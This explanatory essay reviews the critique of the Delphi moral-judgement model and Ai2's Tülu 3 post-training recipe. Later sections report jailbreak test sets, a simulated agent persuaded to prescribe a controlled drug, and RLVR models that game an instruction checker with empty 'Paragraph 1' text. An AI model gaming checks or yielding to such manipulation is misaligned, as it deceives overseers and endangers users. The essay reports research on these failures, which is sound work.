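### Whose judgements?

In the 2021 version of their critique, Talat and colleagues counted sixteen uses of the word "diverse" in the Delphi preprint and asked what it referred to. Delphi's data sources vary, although all of them draw on Reddit to some degree. The Delphi team gave no demographic details about its own annotators, and the annotators of the older datasets were mostly white Americans. The team wrote that they had gathered judgements "regardless of age, gender, or sociocultural background". This means they didn't select people by background, but it doesn't show that the backgrounds varied.

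By 2025 Jiang and colleagues had conceded the point, and they now call for data from a broader, ideally worldwide population. They add that law, anthropology and psychology show important similarities between people's moral systems, so a machine might learn some moral universals. Perhaps it could, but we can't tell from one country's judgements which of them are universal.

Le Bras helped to measure how much the choice of annotators matters. In *NLPositionality* (2023), Santy, Liang, Le Bras and colleagues asked 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries to judge items from existing datasets, then compared their answers with the datasets' labels and the output of models including Delphi. The labels and outputs were closest to the answers of Western, white, college-educated and younger people, and furthest from those of non-binary people and people whose first language isn't English. In *Does Moral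 Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir gave Delphi standard questionnaires about moral principles. Its answers were inconsistent in places, but on the whole they matched the principles associated with the groups its annotators came from.

Both studies support the critics on the question of whose views Delphi reflects. They also slightly support the team, because a descriptive model should pick up the outlook of an identifiable group. AI Weirdness, a blog about the mistakes of AI systems, described Delphi as predicting how the average internet user would answer. "The average American crowdworker" would be more accurate, because crowdworkers made the judgements, even though many of the situations came from Reddit.

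More varied annotators would not have satisfied Talat and colleagues. A description of a population can include conflicting judgements, but a system that has to return one verdict can't follow them all. The argument is then about what Delphi does with the opinions it learned rather than whose opinions they were.

### A survey result or a verdict?

The team presented Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, which reports what people judge to be right without claiming that it is right. Talat and colleagues reply that Delphi could not be descriptive even if the Norm Bank were a perfect sample. A model trained on such a sample could estimate how a population would judge a new case, and the team could check its estimates against surveys and behavioural experiments, as social scientists would with any new instrument. But Delphi outputs "it's wrong", and to call something wrong is to say that it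 ought not to happen. On their view, giving a moral judgement is normative in any context, whatever the developers intend. They also point to the team's talk of a "moral textbook" for machines, since a descriptive model needs no textbook and makes no decisions.

In the revised *Delphi* preprint, the team compare their work with the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll that records people's beliefs without endorsing them. They add that Delphi should not be a moral authority. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues say they release the judgements without vouching for them.

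When asked about eating with the left hand in India, Delphi answered "it is normal". Read as a survey estimate, this means that most people like the Norm Bank's annotators would call it normal. That is probably true, because few Americans object to left-handed eating, and polling more American crowdworkers could check it. Read as advice, it means a traveller can go ahead, which may well offend the hosts, and polling more Americans would not correct that. The wording doesn't show which reading is meant.

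Jiang and colleagues list this answer among Delphi's errors. It may accurately report what American crowdworkers think, so they are judging Delphi by some other standard. That standard could still be descriptive if it is what people in India think, although American annotators could not be expected to supply that. The human-rights probe more clearly used a normative standard, because its scoring assumed that every group should have every right. A pollster who finds that respondents are prejudiced against homeless people publishes the finding. The Delphi team tried to train the prejudice out with Delphi+, a reasonable choice that was also normative.

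Talat and colleagues go too far, though, when they say that context makes no difference. A statement such as "About eight in ten American crowdworkers would call this rude" does not prescribe anything, and Delphi could have answered in that form, much as Scruples records split opinions. The disclaimers on Ask Delphi supply part of the missing context, but readers have to keep them in mind while looking at a verdict stated as plain fact.

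The wording of Delphi's verdicts stops mattering once another program uses them. Researchers have used Delphi to steer agents away from harmful actions in a text-based game and to make chatbots safer. In such systems, the verdict "it's bad" changes what the machine does, and nobody reads it as a poll result. The team mostly proposed this kind of use, and the comparison with the World Values Survey fails here because the researchers who run the survey don't build it into machines to decide what they may do. So Talat and colleagues are right about Delphi in its main intended role. That doesn't rule out using it, since every safety filter imposes norms of some kind. But somebody has to argue that these crowdworkers' judgements are good ones to impose, and showing that Delphi predicts them accurately doesn't do that.

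### Can a majority settle a moral question?

Talat and colleagues think it is a category error to average moral opinions the way one averages a crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox, because morality has no answer that anyone can check on a scale. Some philosophers believe that moral questions do have true answers, but the objection holds even if they are right. The average guess tends to land near the ox's true weight because people's errors go in different directions and cancel out, whereas a shared prejudice pushes everyone the same way. Talat and colleagues mention hostility to Roma people, which is the majority view in parts of Europe, and the past acceptance of slavery. They use the term "populism without democracy" for training a model on the opinions of one moment, because this leaves out the kind of argument that turned people against slavery.

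"Averaging" describes Delphi imprecisely. Talat and colleagues themselves say that such a model learns a probability for each possible judgement of a situation. If it then gives only the most likely one, the result is closer to a vote than to an average, and the answer can leave out a view that 40% of people hold.

The team's reply is Rawls's reflective equilibrium, which lets principles overrule common opinion and so concedes that majorities can be wrong. But Delphi+ and Delphi-Hybrid, their attempts to act on it, don't supply the debate. In Rawls's method, people revise their own views after thinking about them, whereas here the researchers choose the topics and the rules, and the crowdworkers only supply labels. Jiang and colleagues also still use "average human judgement" as a yardstick when they evaluate Delphi-Hybrid, including on cases where their five annotators disagreed. For "helping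 a friend" none of this matters much. It matters for the contested questions that visitors put to Ask Delphi, such as whether drug addicts should go to jail. (Delphi's answer to that one was "They shouldn't.")

The team have given a better answer to a related complaint from Allen and Karlan, who objected that the 2021 preprint dismissed ethical theories as "arbitrary and simplistic" and ignored two decades of work on why machines need both principles and examples. Allen had a personal stake, having written a book on that subject, *Moral Machines* (2009), with Wendell Wallach. The 2025 article cites the book in support of combining the two approaches, and its authors include a philosopher, Regina Rini. Wallach was more welcoming from the start, and on a Carnegie Council podcast presented Delphi as the first serious effort to build a machine that could make moral judgements.

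### Who answers for a verdict?

People can't hold a machine to account as they do each other, and Talat and colleagues argue that Delphi makes it hard to see who should answer for its verdicts. The crowdworkers judged particular cases and neither control nor know about the new verdicts the model builds from their work. The developers can say that the opinions aren't theirs. If a company puts the model inside a larger product, someone who loses out because of a verdict may not know there was one to contest. Talat and colleagues also point out that some laws, including the European Union's data protection regulation, let people challenge automated decisions that affect their rights.

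This worry seems overstated for the public website. People knew that Ask Delphi belonged to Ai2 and complained to and about Ai2, which changed the site and began adjusting how it reviews public releases. The worry is much stronger when Delphi is a hidden component of another product. Saying that the model isn't an authority doesn't help there, because it is used as one. Delphi-Hybrid helps somewhat, since an engineer can trace its verdicts, but the person affected would still need access to that trace and someone with a duty to listen.

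Talat and colleagues would rather machines made no moral judgements at all. A seat belt makes cars safer without understanding ethics, and they think AI safety can work the same way, with AI assisting the people who make decisions. But a chatbot gets requests of every kind and needs some way to separate the harmful ones from the harmless, whereas a seat belt guards against one known danger. Jiang and colleagues point out that millions of people already use chatbots to help make decisions, so developers are shaping machines' moral judgements whether or not they call it that.

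One recent approach is nearly the reverse of Delphi's. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a constitution for them that sets out principles and explains the reasons behind them, whereas Delphi learned from verdicts, mostly without reasons. Choi had compared Delphi's training to teaching a child right from wrong, but parents usually give reasons too, so the comparison fits the constitution better. The constitution is also openly normative and comes from a named company, so critics can quote the sentence they reject and know whom to argue with. It is no more democratic than the Norm Bank, and arguably less so, because a company wrote it, while the Norm Bank was built from the judgements of ordinary people. A model may also fail to notice when a written principle applies, and the experiments with buried facts suggest that noticing can be the harder part.

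## What is in the Tülu 3 recipe, and what did publishing it make possible?

A language model that has only had its first pass over general text will continue whatever you type. If you type a question, it may add more questions, because lists of questions are common online. Post-training is all the later training meant to make the model useful and safe. Companies often let people download a finished model, but they rarely publish its post-training data. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) noted in *Tülu 3* that this data was unreleased for all of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, as of 20 November 2024.

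Ai2 released Tülu 3 that month, along with the prompts, the answers, the code and the models from each intermediate stage, and presented it at the COLM conference in 2025. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Meta has not published the text it trained Llama on, so Tülu 3 is open only from post-training onwards.

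Le Bras is one of the paper's 23 authors. Its list of contributions puts Le Bras in a group of 14 who supported the evaluation tools, removed test questions from the training data and tested rival models. It doesn't credit Le Bras with work on any of the three training stages. The group's work has something in common with WinoGrande, since both are meant to prevent inflated test scores.

### Keeping the test questions out

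The team gathered about 23 million prompts, nearly 22 million of them from a single set of maths problems, and used 939,344 in the first stage of training. Some came from real conversations with chatbots and some from volunteers. Where public data ran short, GPT-4o wrote new prompts. A model writing thousands of maths problems soon repeats itself, so the team gave it a different persona each time, from a list of about 250,000, and asked for a problem related to that persona. WinoGrande had used random words from WikiHow to get the same kind of variety from human writers.

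To find leaked test questions, the team looked for shared runs of eight tokens, the word pieces that a model reads and writes. They counted a test question as leaked if more than half of its tokens lay in runs it shared with one training prompt. One popular public dataset of programming exercises overlapped with 70.7% of HumanEval, a standard coding test. Another, a collection of a million chatbot conversations, overlapped with 90.3% of one set of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety training. The team dropped some of the overlapping datasets and deleted the matching examples from others.

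This method catches a maths problem in which only the numbers have changed, but it misses a thorough paraphrase. The team also tried comparing embeddings, which could in principle find paraphrases, but they couldn't distinguish a paraphrase from a different question on the same topic.

### SFT: imitating example answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to give a high probability to each successive token of an example answer. The team kept existing answers if a person or a leading model had written them. GPT-4o wrote most of the new ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the new Python programs.

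The team then left out one ingredient at a time to see what each contributed to the 8B model. Without the maths data, its score on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, fell from 76.2 to 64.1. Without the persona data, its score on IFEval, which checks instructions such as "answer in exactly three paragraphs", fell from 72.8 to 53.6. Each omission mostly affected only the skill being tested, so SFT largely gives a model the skills its examples cover.

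### DPO: learning from pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. For each prompt, the team collected four answers from a pool of 22 models, sometimes adding the Tülu model itself. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The team took the answer with the highest average as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. This gave 271,409 pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B.

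Let x be the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, and |y| the length of an answer in tokens. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀(y|x) the probability that the model gave it before DPO began. Training minimises −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and

m = (β/|y⁺|) log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − (β/|y⁻|) log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)].

The margin m grows when the preferred answer becomes more likely or the rejected one less likely. At the start π equals π₀, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The team set β to 5, so if training makes each token of the preferred answer about 10% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 10% less likely, m rises to 1.0 and the loss falls to 0.31. The loss flattens as m grows, so pairs that the model already separates well have little further effect.

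Dividing by length is an addition to ordinary DPO that helps stop the model from learning to write longer answers instead of better ones, since human and machine judges both tend to prefer longer answers. In an early comparison, DPO with this change was the only method that improved on the SFT model's average, raising it from 55.7 to 57.3. The same method scored 46.8 with a different setting, so the choice of settings mattered more than the choice of method.

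### RLVR: rewarding answers that a program can check

The third stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes its own answers, and a program checks them. The team used 29,946 prompts, about half of them maths problems with known answers and half of them instructions with a checkable constraint. Training maximises the average, over answers y that the model samples, of

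v(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)].

Here v is 10 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and π₀ is now the model after DPO. The average of the second term is β times the KL divergence between the two models, which penalizes the model being trained for moving away from π₀.

Suppose the model is asked, "Eggs come in boxes of 12. Ana buys three boxes and breaks 5 eggs. How many are left?" It samples four answers, which end in 31, 36, 41 and 7. The checker compares the last number in each with the correct answer, 31, and gives rewards of 10, 0, 0 and 0. A second network, the value model, estimates the reward. If its estimate was 2.5, the first answer scored 7.5 above it and the others 2.5 below. The update therefore makes the tokens of the first answer more likely and those of the others less likely.

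At first there is no penalty, because the model hasn't changed. If the correct answer later becomes 55 times as likely as at the start, the logarithm is about 4. The final 8B model was trained with β at 0.05, which makes the penalty 0.2 and the net reward 9.8.

The checker doesn't assess the reasoning, so an answer that reaches 31 through two mistakes that cancel out also earns 10. If all four answers are wrong and the value model predicted no reward for them, the model learns nothing from the problem.

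Lambert and colleagues call RLVR novel but list its predecessors, including work that used right-or-wrong rewards to train models in maths. Their contribution was to extend the idea to following instructions and make it one stage of training a general assistant.

### How good was the result?

| Score | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, average of 12 tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 62.9 |
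| 8B, GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 83.4 |
| 8B, MATH (competition problems) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 42.5 |
| 8B, IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 80.6 |
| 8B, AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 24.2 |
| 8B, safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 75.2 |
| 70B, average of 12 tests | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 74.1 |
| 405B, average of 10 tests | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 | 79.0 |

Meta built its own assistant, Llama 3.1 Instruct, from the same base model, so the last column compares Ai2's public recipe with Meta's private one. Tülu 3 has the higher average score at every size. The 70B version also beat two closed models of the time, Claude 3.5 Haiku (75.3) and GPT-4o mini (69.6), while the 405B version scored just below GPT-4o (81.6).

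These averages overstate Tülu 3's advantage. At 70B, its whole lead over Llama comes from the chat and safety tests, and Llama is slightly ahead on the other ten, 78.0 to 77.7. Lambert and colleagues also attribute many of the lowest scores to models not following the required format. Qwen 2.5 72B, from Alibaba, scored only 34.2 on a reading test called DROP, and without that test Tülu 3's lead over Qwen shrinks from 3.4 points to about 0.1.

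The team had also used these twelve tests to choose their data and settings. To see how far this had skewed the results, they set aside seven other tests and didn't look at the scores until the models were finished. On those seven, Llama 3.1 Instruct led by 36.4 to 34.2 at 8B and by 51.3 to 47.2 at 70B. Nobody outside Meta knows whether Llama had trained on any of these questions. Still, the public recipe seems to have come close to Meta's without beating it.

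One of the new tests, IFEval-OOD, has the same form as IFEval but different constraints, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence. Tülu 3 70B scored 83.2 on IFEval but 27.8 on IFEval-OOD, and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 88.0 and 34.5. Some of the new constraints may be harder, but Lambert and colleagues suspect that the models had learned IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint rather than how to follow instructions in general.

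Most of the improvement after SFT came from DPO. RLVR added 3.3 points on GSM8K at 8B and nothing at 70B, where the model was already at 93.5. It helped more at 405B, where it raised the MATH score from 59.9 to 67.3. Part of that gain was recovery, because DPO had lowered the score from 63.4 to 59.9.

The paper also reports what didn't work. In online DPO, the model samples two answers as it trains, and a reward model, a network trained to predict preferences, picks the better one. This did little or nothing for GSM8K and lowered the MATH score. Rejection sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the best for further training, gained too little to justify the computing time. Adding a reward model's scores to the checker's in RLVR made the results noisier. Companies seldom publish such failures, but knowing about them can save other researchers a lot of wasted effort.

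### How Tülu 3 learned to refuse

About 111,000 of the SFT prompts, or 12%, concern safety and refusal. One set, CoCoNot, covers requests that a model should turn down or question because they are, for example, dangerous, incomplete or impossible to answer. It also includes harmless requests that resemble these, to discourage the model from refusing too much. Two larger sets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, mix harmful and harmless requests, some of them written as jailbreaks. Removing all this data lowered the 8B model's safety score after SFT from 93.1 to 74.7 but hardly changed most other scores.

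The safety score averages six tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, two of which also check that it answers harmless ones. A classifier called WildGuard identifies the refusals. Two of the tests come from the same projects as the training data, so high scores on them are unsurprising. On Do-Anything-Now, a set of jailbreaks that tell the model it is free of its rules, Tülu 3 70B refused 67.7%, compared with 80.0% for Llama and 93.3% for Qwen.

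Safety also got worse after SFT. On Do-Anything-Now, the 8B model's score fell from 88.3 to 69.7 with DPO and then to 62.0 with RLVR. Every request in that test is harmful, so the lower scores can't be explained by the model becoming less over-cautious. The most likely cause is the instructions that GPT-4o followed when it rated answers. The four qualities it rated don't include harmlessness, and under the honesty guideline, a refusal counts as a sign of uncertainty and scores 3 out of 5. Training on these ratings may therefore teach a model to refuse less.

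These ratings reflect GPT-4o's judgement of what a good answer is, as do the many example refusals it wrote. Delphi learned from crowdworkers whose backgrounds the researchers at least partly knew, whereas OpenAI hasn't published how it trained GPT-4o. So the most open recipe of its time relied heavily on a closed model's preferences. This was avoidable, because models trained on ratings from Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, scored almost the same on average (57.2, against 57.3 with GPT-4o). Using Llama would have made the judge easier to study, though Meta would still have chosen the preferences it was trained on.

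### From refusing to acting

Tülu 3's safety tests mostly measure whether a model refuses bad requests. They provide little evidence about the safety of agents, which are models that use tools to act on a user's behalf. Lambert and colleagues left agents for future work. Le Bras also co-authored a study of agents, *HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which COLM published in 2025.

In HAICOSYSTEM, one language model plays a user, another is the agent under test, and a third simulates the responses of the agent's tools. The agent doesn't know the user's goal, which may be malicious. In one scenario, a user persuades an agent to prescribe a controlled drug without checking who the patient is. GPT-4o then checks the conversation against a checklist for that scenario and four general categories of risk, and the conversation counts as risky if it fails on any of them.

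The conference version reports safety risks in more than half of 1,840 simulated conversations across 92 scenarios. An expanded version reports them in 62% of more than 8,000 conversations across 132 scenarios. The researchers chose the scenarios to be dangerous, so these figures don't estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. Comparisons between conditions are more informative. On scenarios based on Do-Anything-Now, GPT-4-turbo showed up to three times as many risks over a whole conversation as in a single exchange. Developers can train models on published jailbreaks, but a simulated user can try something else when the first attempt fails. In other scenarios, well-meaning users sometimes made agents safer by supplying missing information.

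Language models fill almost every role in this set-up, so their mistakes could distort the results. When experts checked 100 conversations, GPT-4o's verdicts were 90% accurate, and 92% of the simulated users were believable. This is good enough for finding weaknesses but not for certifying an agent as safe, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest Delphi as a possible additional judge and warn against training agents on their scenarios, because the agents might learn to satisfy the judge without becoming safer.

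### Pleasing the checker

Tülu 3 has a small example of this problem. When the team weakened the penalty for drift in RLVR, some models produced meaningless text that satisfied the checker. Even with a stronger penalty, a model asked to give the length of a pen in five paragraphs wrote only "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on up to five. Lambert and colleagues include this among their examples of models that had not gone wrong. The checker counted the paragraphs but didn't test their content. The penalty for drift limits the damage but doesn't remove the cause, which is that training rewards models for passing a checker that measures only part of what people want. A better checker would catch this case but would still miss other things people want.

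### Does RLVR add ability?

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers became much better known in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Researchers then disagreed about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at using those it already has.

Yang Yue and colleagues argued for the second view in a 2025 paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. The models trained with RLVR did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and solved more problems when given enough attempts. In the egg example, a model that is right one time in four can already solve the problem, and RLVR makes it do so more often.

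*Spurious Rewards*, by Rulin Shao and colleagues, raised a different doubt the same year. They trained a Qwen maths model with random rewards, and it gained 21.4 points on a maths test, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of that gain must have come from behaviour the model had already learned. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama and Olmo models, so the result is more a warning about experiments on Qwen than an objection to Tülu 3.

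Tülu 3's results fit the view that RLVR mostly brings out existing ability. The 405B model gained more than five points on MATH in only 25 training steps, which is very little time to learn new mathematics. But these runs were short and used fairly easy problems, so they can't rule out that a model could build new skills over a much longer run that starts with problems it sometimes solves and moves on to harder ones.

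### Fully open models in late 2026

Ai2 used the Tülu 3 recipe almost immediately for the assistant versions of its Olmo 2 models. *Olmo 3*, announced in November 2025, was more open than Tülu 3 could be because Ai2 had also trained the base model. Ai2 could therefore publish every stage and let people trace the model's behaviour back to the training data. In disputes like the one over RLVR, researchers can check what a model had seen before reinforcement learning began.

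Fully open models have also found some practical use. According to Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud*, the collaboration platform Nextcloud chose Olmo 3 for customers who want to run AI on their own machines. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 began a week of further open releases, including Olmicro, five base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters for studying how models learn on modest computing power, and DR Tulu 2, a research agent with 4 billion parameters that learned to search in simulated environments. All of these are far smaller than the largest Tülu 3, whose reinforcement learning Ai2 had to stop early because it lacked computing power. They best suit people who want to study a model, change it or run it themselves.
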